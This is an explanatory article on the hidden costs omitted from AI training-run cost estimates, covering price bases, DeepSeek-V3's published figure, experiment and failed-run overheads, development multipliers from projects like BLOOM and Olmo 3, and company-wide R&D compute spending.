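# Costs left out of estimates of what it takes to develop AI models

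## What a training-run cost estimate counts

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, consists of billions of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model gives useful output. This takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, mostly Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's equivalent, tensor processing units (TPUs). Published figures for a model's cost usually cover the use of those chips during the training run that produced the released model. They leave out the cost of earlier experiments, the people who designed the model, the data, and running the model after training.

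### The final training run

Developers train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in a huge, general collection of text, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). In post-training, developers refine the model by showing it examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed (reinforcement learning). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, defines the two stages similarly.

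A training-run cost estimate covers only the final training run, meaning the pre-training and post-training that directly produced the released model. Denain and Wu (2026) use the term this way in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. When a company releases both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, they count the base model's compute only once. The final run excludes attempts that the developer abandoned halfway, as well as small test models, however much the engineers learned from them.

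### From chips to dollars

The simplest estimate is the number of GPU-hours multiplied by the price of a GPU-hour. A GPU-hour is one chip occupied for one hour, whether or not it does useful work. Few of the leading developers now publish enough information to calculate this. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models.

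For those models an analyst has to start from the amount of arithmetic. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A standard rule of thumb for language models is six FLOP per parameter per training token: two to run the model forward and four to work out how to adjust it. The cost then follows from

> cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

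Everything before the last multiplication sign is an estimate of GPU-hours. The peak is the chip's maximum arithmetic speed according to its manufacturer. Utilisation is the share of that speed that goes into the model's own calculations. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

Utilisation and price are usually guesses, and the estimate is quite sensitive to both. Denain and Wu take a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second for Nvidia's H800, a version of its H100 chip for the Chinese market. They assume utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. They assume lower utilisation for reinforcement learning because the model spends much of the time generating attempts, which keeps the chips less busy. Their article gives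 this range as 5 to 20 percent in the main text but 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. The same computation would cost twenty times as much at 1 percent utilisation as at 20 percent.

The FLOP count is also uncertain. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published Denain and Wu's article, keeps a public database of more than 3,500 models and grades its entries by reliability. "Confident" entries are accurate within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. Cost is proportional to FLOP in the formula, so an error in the FLOP count changes the cost estimate by the same factor.

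### Three prices for the same chips

Even with the GPU-hours settled, an hour of a chip has no single price. Analysts use three different bases, and headlines rarely mention which.

Cloud rental is the easiest pricing method to apply. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used historical rental rates to match each model with a price for its type of chip, its date and its likely provider (Microsoft's cloud for OpenAI, Google's for Google). A rental price includes electricity and networking, and it also has to cover the provider's buildings, staff and profit. Public rates tend to overstate what a large developer pays, because most large developers own their chips or negotiate private deals.

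Amortised ownership plus energy is the basis that Cottier and colleagues prefer. The chips are still worth something when the run ends, so the method charges the run only for the value they lose while it lasts. It begins with the cost of acquiring a chip, including its share of the server and the network: roughly the price of the bare chip times 1.64 for the server, times 1.23 for the network. The hardware then loses value at the rate at which newer chips improve, which leaves it worth about 72 percent of its purchase price after a year. For a given run,

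> amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate of depreciation. Electricity comes on top. The analyst multiplies chip-hours by the chip's rated power, the fraction of that power it actually draws, an allowance for cooling and power distribution, and the price per kilowatt-hour. Across their models the chips themselves make up 44 percent of the total on average, the rest of the server 29 percent, the network 17 percent and energy 9 percent. The data-centre building, its staff and maintenance, and interest on any loan for the hardware are all missing.

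*DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, uses a market price of $30,000 for one H100 chip. Adding the chip's share of server and network costs brings the total to about $60,000. At that price, a new chip loses roughly $2.20 of value per hour, not counting electricity.

The third basis, the purchase price of the cluster, gives by far the largest figure. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, cost $800 million to acquire. That is twenty times the final run's amortised cost of $40 million. The purchase price is the relevant figure for someone asking who can afford to enter the field, because a company has to raise the money before it can train anything. The amortised figure is better for studying the economics of a company that will keep using its chips for years.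 A new entrant also has to pay for more than servers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre in 2026 at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, with servers making up 60 percent of the total cost of ownership.

No fixed factor converts an estimate from one basis to another. In the data of Cottier and colleagues, which end in 2023, cloud rental gave costs about twice as high on average as amortised ownership. Epoch AI later estimated that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 246 million H100-hours to train, and priced the run both ways. Renting at $1.90 to $2.20 an hour gave a median of $490 million, and depreciation plus power gave the same figure. The gap between rental and ownership figures depends on the state of the rental market and on how old the chips are when the run begins, while the gap between either figure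 and the purchase price depends on how long the run lasts. So the difference between a rental figure for one model and the purchase price of another model's cluster reflects the accounting methods more than the models.

### The DeepSeek-V3 figure

The best-known training-run estimate of recent years is for DeepSeek-V3, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It performed about as well as the leading American models of the time on many tests. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the GPU-hours for each stage of the final run and prices them at an assumed rent of $2 per H800 GPU-hour.

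| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension (training on longer texts) | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's count of GPU-hours is more reliable than its dollar figure. The hours come from its own record of the run and are consistent with the other details it gives: 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, 14.8 trillion tokens, and a cluster of 2,048 chips that finished pre-training in under two months. The dollar figure rests on an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. Interconnects points out that outsiders do not know whether DeepSeek owns or rents its chips. If it bought these 2,048 at $30,000 each, the price of an H100, it paid about $61 million for the chips alone, and outside analysts believe it has many times more.

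DeepSeek-V3 is also a good test of the FLOP formula, because DeepSeek published the GPU-hours it used. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so the rule of thumb gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training. Spread over 2.664 million GPU-hours, that is 35 percent of the H800's peak 16-bit speed. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format, and against the higher peak that Denain and Wu use for that format, the figure is nearer 23 percent. Without the published hours, an outsider using the correct FLOP count, Denain and Wu's ranges and the 16-bit peak could have estimated a cost anywhere from about $4 million to about $18 million.

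*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours for DeepSeek's training run, within roughly a tenth of what DeepSeek reported. Its cost estimate is $2.9 million, around half of DeepSeek's. Nearly all of that difference comes from the price per GPU-hour, which works out at about $1.16 instead of $2.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that its $5.576 million figure covers only the official training of the model and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of a model or dataset to measure its effect. DeepSeek had already shown that two of V3's main design choices worked in an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2, whose training is also excluded from the figure. V3's post-training drew on a separate series of DeepSeek models,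 R1, to teach it to reason. The 5,000 GPU-hours in the table seem too few to include developing R1 as well, and Interconnects lists an early R1 model among the things the published figure leaves out.

Many readers took the number for the price of the whole model anyway. The Interconnects article, written within weeks of the release, opens by warning against using the number as a guide to what frontier models cost. Its author later added a note that the criticism was aimed at the public's reaction, since DeepSeek itself had stated the figure's limits. The article defends using the figure to judge how efficiently a developer turns chip time into a capable model, but calls it deceptive as the price of the model.

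Academic papers have since repeated the number, usually to compare it with the cost of another model. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, compares $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3 with $50–100 million for GPT-4 and concludes that V3 was far more cost-efficient. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares "$5–6M" with about $100 million for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. DeepSeek may well have been more efficient, but these comparisons can't show by how much, because its figure is a rental price for a final run and the OpenAI figures have no stated basis. The comparison with GPT-4o also applies the December 2024 figure to a version of V3 that DeepSeek released in March 2025, so the figure can't include any training done for that update.

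### Growth in the cost of final runs

A single figure like DeepSeek's is hard to interpret without a series of comparable estimates. The standard series comes from Cottier and colleagues, who applied the amortised method to 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. The cost of the final run grew by a factor of 2.4 per year from 2016 (90 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months. Using cloud rental prices instead, for 36 models, gave a factor of 2.5 per year. The choice of method therefore hardly affects the trend, although it matters a good deal for the level of any one estimate. The weakest inputs are the values of Google's TPUs, which the researchers had to infer because Google does not sell the chips. Excluding models trained on TPUs raises the growth rate to a factor of about 3 per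 year.

(These numbers are from the revised version of the paper. The summary from June 2024, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, has 45 models and 2.6 times per year for cloud rental.)

Cottier and colleagues also used a third method, for four models only. It multiplies the cost of the final run by a development multiplier, the ratio of all the computing that went into a model to the computing in its final run, and adds the pay of research staff. According to Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2025), Epoch AI's long-running cost series counts only the hardware value used up in the final training run and the electricity for that run, including cooling and power distribution.

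Cottier and colleagues extended their trend of 2.4 times per year and projected a cost of about $1 billion for the costliest model made public by the start of 2027. With a month to go, Epoch AI's data don't clearly show whether costs are on track to reach that figure. In September 2025, its *Data on AI Models* still put growth at 2.4 times per year. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in training costs at 3.5 times per year but gives no method or starting date for the figure. The figure may come from dividing the growth in training compute on the same page (5 times per year) by the growth in chip performance per dollar (1.49 times per year), which gives about 3.4. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's amortised data up to July 2026 and finds a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4. That is only about 2 times per year, and it would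 put the record near $400 million.

Missing models probably explain part of the slower growth in Poleg's chart. A record based only on models with estimates leaves out any more expensive model without one. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that about half of Epoch AI's 1,102 notable models had no figure for training compute, including many of the newest leading models. The highest compute estimate available is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026. Assuming H100s running at 30 percent of peak speed and rented for $2 an hour each, the formula gives a cost of about $1.8 billion. The real cost could be well below this because newer chips do more work per dollar. The figure is also based on rental prices, so it does not belong on Poleg's chart. Still, it suggests that the billion-dollar projection was not far off.

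### Costs outside the estimate

All of these figures, on whichever price basis, describe the final run. They omit the following costs, wholly or in part:

- experiments and failed runs on the way to a particular model
- research computing that serves several of a company's models at once, or models it never releases
- hardware failures, idle chips and the upkeep of computing clusters
- collecting, buying, labelling and generating data
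- researchers' pay, and the AI agents that now do some of the research
- running the finished model, which is known as inference

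## Experiments and failed runs behind a single model

Before the final training run, engineers choose the model's architecture, training data mix and training settings. They make most of these choices by training other models and comparing the results. An estimate for the final run excludes all of this computing, and often also excludes the computing the developer lost when that run went wrong.

### What developers run first

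Most experiments use small models. To fit a scaling law, engineers train models of increasing size, draw a curve through their errors and extend it to predict how a much larger model will perform. They usually throw the small models away. In a hyperparameter search, they try different values for the settings that training doesn't adjust, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters. In an ablation, they test whether a single change is worth keeping.

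Hugging Face, a company that builds and hosts open models, relied on ablations to develop SmolLM3, a 2025 model with 3 billion parameters trained on 11 trillion tokens. According to the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the company ran most of them on a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 45 billion tokens. One ablation found that a less resource-intensive form of attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another, performed as well as the standard form.

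Some problems only show up in large models, so a developer may also train a trial model close to the final size. More than a thousand researchers built BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, in a year-long open project, and they trained a 104-billion-parameter model along the way. In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) put the energy used by the 104-billion-parameter model at 62 percent of the final run's. Evaluating the various models on tests used another 10 percent.

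### How the trials add up

If a developer runs *n* trials, each with a fraction *f* of the final run's compute in FLOP, the trials cost *n* × *f* final runs. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, *f* is the ratio of the parameter counts times the ratio of the token counts. For one SmolLM3 ablation,

> f = (1 billion ÷ 3 billion) × (45 billion ÷ 11 trillion) ≈ 0.0014

So a hundred ablations use 14 percent as much compute as the final run, and about 730 would use the same amount. A single rehearsal at 60 percent of the final run's compute would use as much as 440 ablations. The number of experiments in a project is therefore a poor guide to their cost unless their sizes are also known.

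The compute used in scaling-law experiments depends on how large the models are and how many times engineers train each size. Suppose each model in a series has half the parameters of the next one up and trains on half as many tokens, so it needs a quarter of the compute. Together, the models below the final one then use a third as much compute as the final run (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on). Without the two largest of these smaller models, the total falls to about 2 percent of the final run. Trying five learning rates at every size multiplies either total by five.

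In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) use an older formula in which the cost of a result is proportional to E × D × H, where E is the cost of processing one example, D is the number of examples and H is the number of experiments. They write that developers most often report E × D and leave out H. Taken literally, the formula treats every experiment as being as large as the final run, which would greatly overestimate the cost of developing a modern language model.

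### Runs that diverge

Training can also fail partway through. The loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, normally falls during training. Sometimes it shoots up and doesn't come back down, which is called divergence. Engineers usually return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), change a setting and resume training. The computing done since that checkpoint is wasted.

The best public record of experiments and failed runs behind a single model is for OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to match OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 2020. Meta released the engineers' logbook along with the model. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate each time the loss diverged. They learned to pick restart points by watching two internal signals that tended to go wrong just before a divergence.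 Partway through the run, they also tried a simpler training algorithm, but progress stalled and they switched back. Faulty hardware caused further restarts, at least 35 of them manual.

An estimate based on parameters and tokens leaves out this wasted work because it counts each training token once, even if the engineers had to repeat the step. A count of GPU-hours may include it, depending on which hours the developer counts. For OPT-175B, Cottier and colleagues take 793.5 hours of training time, or about 33 days, from the logbook. However, Zhang and colleagues describe hardware failures over two months. If Meta reserved all 992 chips for that whole period, it used nearly twice as much chip time as it would have in 33 days, though some of the difference comes from faulty machines rather than divergence.

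Bugs can be as costly as divergence. *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a blog post about SmolLM3, describes a restart at the 1-trillion-token mark. By then the team had spent 9 percent of the planned run, equivalent to about 67 ablations. In Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), the team complains that published research shows only what worked. The omissions they list include loss spikes, nights spent debugging the data-loading code, and a subtle bug in the code that splits the model across chips.

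### Early accounts of whole projects

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) uses the logs of every training job behind one published model, LISA, to measure the computation its development required. LISA analysed the grammar of sentences, and the paper introducing it won a best-paper award in 2018. Training the model once took 120 GPU-hours. The whole project ran for 172 days and took 239,942 GPU-hours, about 2,000 times as many, over 4,789 jobs that included 123 small hyperparameter searches. At cloud prices, one training run cost $52 to $175 and the whole project cost $103,000 to $350,000.

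This ratio is accurate for research in which the final model is tiny. The average job lasted about 50 hours, or 42 percent of a full training, so the researchers were testing their ideas at close to full size. They could afford thousands of these jobs because each cost less than about $100, but nobody can afford that many for a model whose final run costs millions of dollars.

A year later, *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (Sharir, Peleg and Shoham, 2020) gave two prices for BERT, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. The lower price covered one run. The higher, "fully loaded" price covered ten runs of each of two configurations, to allow for tuning and for random variation between runs.

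| Parameters | One run | Fully loaded |
|---|---|---|
| 110 million | $2,500 | $50,000 |
| 340 million | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| 1.5 billion | $80,000 | $1.6 million |

The factor of 20 is an assumption, although the prices per run come from the authors' own company, AI21 Labs. They didn't apply that factor to larger models. For T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, they guessed at two or three full-size runs and hundreds of small ones, for a total of perhaps $10 million. A single run would cost $1.3 million or more, so the factor is nearly 8. They also pointed out that tuning on small models first saves a lot of money, and later developers have done this.

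### BLOOM and LLaMA

Two large open models from 2022 and 2023 came with figures for the whole project. For one of them, BLOOM, Luccioni and colleagues added up all the computing the project did on a French public supercomputer. The final run used 433 of 1,163 MWh, or 37 percent, which gives a development multiplier of 2.7. A 104-billion-parameter model used the next largest share, followed by models with 1 billion parameters (14 percent of the total) and 13 billion (7 percent). Data processing, benchmarking and similar jobs used 5 percent.

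The multiplier from the final run to the whole project depends a lot on the unit. BLOOM's final run used Nvidia's A100 chips, but about two thirds of the project's 3.46 million GPU-hours were on the older and slower V100. Counting GPU-hours gives a multiplier of 3.2, while weighting them by each chip's peak speed, assuming equal utilisation, gives about 2.0. The 2.0 multiplier is the right one to apply to a FLOP estimate of the final run, since 3.2 would overstate the project's total compute by more than half.

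Developers may also differ on what counts as an experiment. The BLOOM project released some of its smaller models, so part of the other 63 percent went into models that people could use. Luccioni and colleagues reasonably count these as part of the work of developing the large model, but a developer with a different release policy could report the same work as several final runs.

Meta used a much cruder method for its first LLaMA models, four models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters. *LLaMA* (2023) gives 777 MWh for the four final runs and 2,638 MWh for all development, a ratio of 3.4. The larger figure rests on an estimate that Meta used 2,048 A100s for about five months, not on job logs, so it also covers any time the chips stood idle. The arithmetic is also slightly off. At the 400 watts per chip and 10 percent overhead that the paper assumes, 2,638 MWh is only four months' use,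 while five months would come to about 3,300 MWh and a ratio of 4.2. Counting only the final run of the 65-billion-parameter model, at 449 MWh, gives a ratio of 5.9 even with the published total.

### The OLMo models

The most detailed evidence comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its models, data and training records under the name OLMo. For models up to 13 billion parameters, Morrison and colleagues measured the power draw of one server in each run and scaled it up to the rest. The 813 development runs they counted used 680,000 GPU-hours and 459 MWh. The final runs used 913 MWh, so development and final runs together used 1.5 times as much electricity as the final runs alone.

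About 70 percent of the development energy went to models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, the same sizes as the largest final models. Each experiment used little energy because it was short. The 375 runs at 7 billion parameters averaged 0.52 MWh each, a third of a percent of the 157 MWh used for OLMo 2 7B's final run. The study dealt mainly with pre-training, so it provides little information about the resources needed to develop a post-training recipe.

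Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, repeated the exercise for Olmo 3, with very different results. Olmo 3 has two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters, each with one version that follows instructions directly and one that reasons at length before it answers. The final runs for all four models took 1.49 million GPU-hours, and the total was 8.34 million, or 5.6 times as much. That total doesn't include the computing that generated training data.

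| Stage | Final runs (thousand GPU-hours) | Development (thousand GPU-hours) | Total ÷ final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1,285 | 2,790 | 3.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62 | 2,419 | 40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21 | 278 | 14 |
| Preference optimisation | 2 | 65 | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning | 115 | 1,297 | 12 |
| All stages | 1,485 | 6,850 | 5.6 |

Mid-training is a short phase that follows the main pre-training and uses a more carefully chosen mix of data. Preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Both have very high ratios because the final run is short and the team tried many recipes. However, pre-training and mid-training together took three quarters of the development time.

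The 2026 paper understates the rise in development's share of total compute, which it describes as going from about 50 percent to 82 percent. In the 2025 paper, development compute was 50 percent of *training* compute, and so only a third of the total. The gap between development and final runs should also be smaller in FLOP than in GPU-hours, because experiments tend to have lower utilisation and so perform fewer FLOP per hour of chip time. The 2026 paper suggests the opposite, also citing lower utilisation.

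Hugging Face's figures for SmolLM3 are closer to those for the earlier OLMo models. According to the blog post on its training, ablations and debugging took more than 160,000 GPU-hours, a little over half as many as the final run. The post calls experimentation "often the most expensive part of the entire project", which doesn't follow from these figures.

| Project | What the figures measure | Total ÷ final |
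|---|---|---|
| LISA, 2018 | GPU-hours in complete job logs | 2,000 |
| OPT-175B, 2022 | Developers' rough statement | about 2 |
| BLOOM, 2022 | Energy, whole project | 2.7 |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Energy, cluster use over the development period | 3.4 |
| OLMo models to 13 billion parameters, 2025 | Energy, mainly pre-training | 1.5 |
| SmolLM3, 2025 | GPU-hours for ablations and debugging | over 1.5 |
| Olmo 3, 2026 | GPU-hours, all training stages | 5.6 |

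### The 1.2-to-4 multiplier

Most developers publish nothing of this kind, so analysts have to assume a multiplier. The best-known one comes from Cottier and colleagues, who used it to estimate the full development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. They put the total at 1.2 to 4 times the final run, with 90 percent confidence and a median of 2.2.

Cottier and colleagues had four pieces of evidence. For GPT-3, they added up the compute for the smaller models in the same family and got 14 percent of the main run. This gives a multiplier of 1.14, which they call almost certainly too low because it leaves out failures and all other experiments. For BLOOM, they used the 63 percent spent outside the final run. The OPT developers put their total at "roughly 2x higher" than the largest run, which could strictly mean three times as much, but Cottier and colleagues read it as twice.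 Finally, an estimate for all of Meta's AI computing put experimentation at half the compute used for training.

From these they judged that a factor close to 2 was a reasonable median. For the top of the range they reasoned that a developer might plausibly need several large experiments before the final run, "say, 4x". They then chose a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the multiplier follows a bell curve. This guarantees positive values and allows for a long upper tail. It also means that the two ends of the interval determine the median:

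> median = √(1.2 × 4) ≈ 2.2

These four cases are weak evidence for a number that doubles the estimated cost of a model. None is a full measurement of a leading commercial model. The GPT-3 case is a lower bound, and the Meta ratio covers a whole company's work and already counts some tuning and retraining as "training". The BLOOM figure, which the paper attributes to smaller models, also includes evaluation and data processing. *BLOOM* (2022), the project's own paper on the model, lists evaluation among the processes behind the 63 percent. GPT-3 and OPT-175B are also two of the four models to which the result is applied, so only GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra could show whether it holds for other models, and neither has a public figure to check it against.

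Applying the multiplier to GPT-4 raises the cost of hardware and energy from $40 million for the final run to about $90 million in total. The ends of the interval would give $48 million and $160 million, and Olmo 3's multiplier of 5.6 would give $224 million. The distribution puts the chance of a multiplier that high at only about 1 in 200, which now looks too confident. LLaMA's multiplier of 3.4 was already public when Cottier and colleagues wrote their paper, and including it would have raised their estimate.

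Olmo 3 isn't a good replacement for the old range either. Its largest pre-training run took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule, roughly 1/800 of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. It is also the only project here with a full account of a modern post-training process. The next section discusses company-wide spending data, which cover much larger developers but can't be broken down to show spending on the experiments behind one model.

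### Why the ratio varies

Reusing an existing recipe saves many experiments. Zhang and colleagues took most of OPT's architecture and settings from GPT-3, partly to reduce the risk of instability, and SmolLM3 started from the design of Meta's Llama models. Both models have low multipliers, but they depended on experiments that others had paid for. A developer that builds on its own previous model, as DeepSeek did with V3, also relies on earlier experiments. A low multiplier is therefore a poor guide to what a newcomer would spend developing the same model without a published recipe.

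A larger final model should also lower the multiplier. If a company keeps its ablations at 1 billion parameters and makes the final model ten times larger, each ablation becomes a smaller fraction of the final run. The Olmo 3 table fits this pattern, with a multiplier of 3.2 for pre-training, where the final run is huge, and 35 for preference optimisation, where it is tiny. But larger models don't always have lower multipliers. Olmo 3's largest model has more than twice the parameters of the largest earlier OLMo model, and the multiplier for the project nearly quadrupled.

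Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of training stages. Pre-training alone needs one major cycle of development, while Olmo 3 had at least six, each with its own data and settings to choose. This must explain part of the rise, but not all of it, because pre-training and mid-training on their own have a multiplier of 4.9, and the 2025 study had already included experiments on mid-training recipes. The team must also have spent far more on experiments in the early stages, relative to the final runs, than it had before. The published numbers don't show whether it needed to or simply had more chips available.

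The cost of experiments also depends heavily on how well small trials predict large runs. When the predictions hold up, a developer can make nearly all its decisions at a fraction of a percent of the final cost. But they can fail, as they did for OPT. Its engineers dropped parts of the dataset that caused instability in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and the 175-billion-parameter run still diverged repeatedly. A developer that doesn't trust its small trials has to pay for large ones, and one or two of those can cost more than hundreds of ablations, as the 104-billion-parameter model did in the BLOOM project.

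Some of the variation comes only from differences in record-keeping. Strubell and colleagues had logs that included even jobs that crashed after three minutes. Meta's cluster estimate for LLaMA would include abandoned runs even if nobody had logged them, but it would also include time when chips sat idle. A total compiled from a list of named experiments can easily miss work that the team abandoned without recording, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has.

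The split between development and final runs also depends on how runs are classified. The 2025 OLMo study counts 913 MWh as "final" runs, including about 84 MWh for models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting those as development raises the multiplier from 1.5 to 1.7. For Olmo 3, the team fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model twice with different learning rates and merged the results. Both runs count as final because both contributed to the released model. If the team had kept only the better one, the other would have counted as a hyperparameter trial, although its cost would have been the same.

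## Research computing spread across a company's models

Project records like those for BLOOM and Olmo 3 cover the work on one model or one family of models. A large AI company also does a lot of computing that belongs to no particular model. Some researchers work on new architectures or training algorithms with no release in mind. Some models go through a full training run but are never released. An experiment on how to mix training data may guide every model the company trains over the next two years, and a batch of synthetic data (training data that another model generated) may go into several of them. Adding up the logs for every released model would still miss some of this computing.

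### Working down from company spending

The alternative is to start from the company's total. R&D compute is all the computing a company uses for research and development, including its final training runs but not the computing that serves customers. When a company's yearly spending on R&D compute is public, an analyst can estimate what the final runs of that year's models cost and divide:

> final-run share = cost of final runs ÷ R&D compute spending
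>
> development multiplier = 1 ÷ final-run share

Like Meta's cluster estimate for LLaMA, this top-down method includes work that nobody logged, but it can't separate cancelled runs, ablations, basic research and idle chips from one another.

The method also needs a rule for matching spending to models, because companies release models months after paying to train them. Denain and Wu assume a delay of one quarter. For example, they compare the spending of the Chinese developer Z.ai from July 2024 to June 2025 with the models it released from October 2024 to September 2025. They have results for three companies: OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer. Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

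| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Final runs | Final-run share | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

For every dollar spent on the final runs of released models, OpenAI spent more than nine on other research computing, Z.ai about seven and MiniMax a little over three. Each company's final-run cost here is its final-run share multiplied by its spending total.

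The company reported its R&D spending, but the cost of the final runs is mostly estimated from FLOP, using the formula and the ranges for utilisation and price given earlier. An error in utilisation or price therefore changes the estimated cost of the final runs but not the R&D total. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulations with different values, each using the same price and utilisation assumptions for all of a company's models. This is cautious, because using separate values for each model would have let the errors partly cancel.

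If MiniMax paid $3.00 per GPU-hour, the top of the range, and reached only 15 percent utilisation, the bottom of the range for pre-training, its final runs would have cost about 2.2 times the central estimate, or 49 percent of its R&D compute. The same assumptions give 27 percent for Z.ai. The finding that final runs take less than half of the spending still holds, but only narrowly for MiniMax.

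### OpenAI in 2024

The OpenAI figures come from an earlier analysis by Epoch AI, which took the company's spending from reports in The Information and The New York Times. According to those reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, plus $1 billion on research compute, amortised over "multiple years". OpenAI owned few AI chips at the time, so the figures cover rented computing and don't include the cost of building data centres.

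OpenAI amortised its research compute, charging only part of the cost to 2024 and leaving the rest for later years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule, so the $1 billion charge implies that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute during the year. Adding the $3 billion for training gives the total of $5 billion. The calculation also assumes that none of the charge came from research in earlier years. If some of it did, OpenAI bought less than $2 billion of research compute in 2024.

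The amortisation assumption matters less than it seems to. A three-year schedule would raise the total to $6 billion and the multiplier to 12.5, while using the $1 billion without adjustment would lower them to $4 billion and 8.3. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates "training" from "research", so Epoch AI adds the two together. Even the $3 billion for training alone is more than six times the cost of the final runs, so OpenAI must have counted a lot of other work as training.

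The estimate of the final runs is less secure, because one model accounts for most of it. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips than about the FLOP. It therefore worked from the size of the cluster (40,000 to 100,000 H100s), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the rental price ($1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour). With the geometric midpoint of each range,

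> 63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

That leaves about $90 million for everything else, including GPT-4o, the first o-series reasoning models and the video generator Sora Turbo. Epoch AI guessed how many FLOP these took. Its range for GPT-4o is 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the middle of that range would cost about $40 million at 30 percent utilisation and $2 an hour.

If the three GPT-4.5 ranges are independent and log-normal, they combine into an 80 percent interval of roughly $200 million to $750 million for the cost of the run. OpenAI's multiplier would then be between 6 and 17. The figure of 10 is quite rough, but only an unusual combination of errors would bring it down to 4.

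The spending total is partly a projection, because the reports drew on documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, before the last quarter of the year. Zitron has since reported, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, that OpenAI's audited accounts show $7.81 billion of research and development spending for 2024, a total that would normally include staff as well as computing. Five billion dollars of R&D compute would be 64 percent of that total, which is plausible but doesn't confirm the estimate.

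### MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax has the lowest multiplier of the three companies, but that figure depends heavily on a guess about the cost of one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu could only estimate that its final training run cost between $5 million and $51 million (90 percent interval), with a median of $18 million. They consider this estimate reasonable because the Hailuo family of models brought in 32.7 percent of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more on training the models that earn the most.

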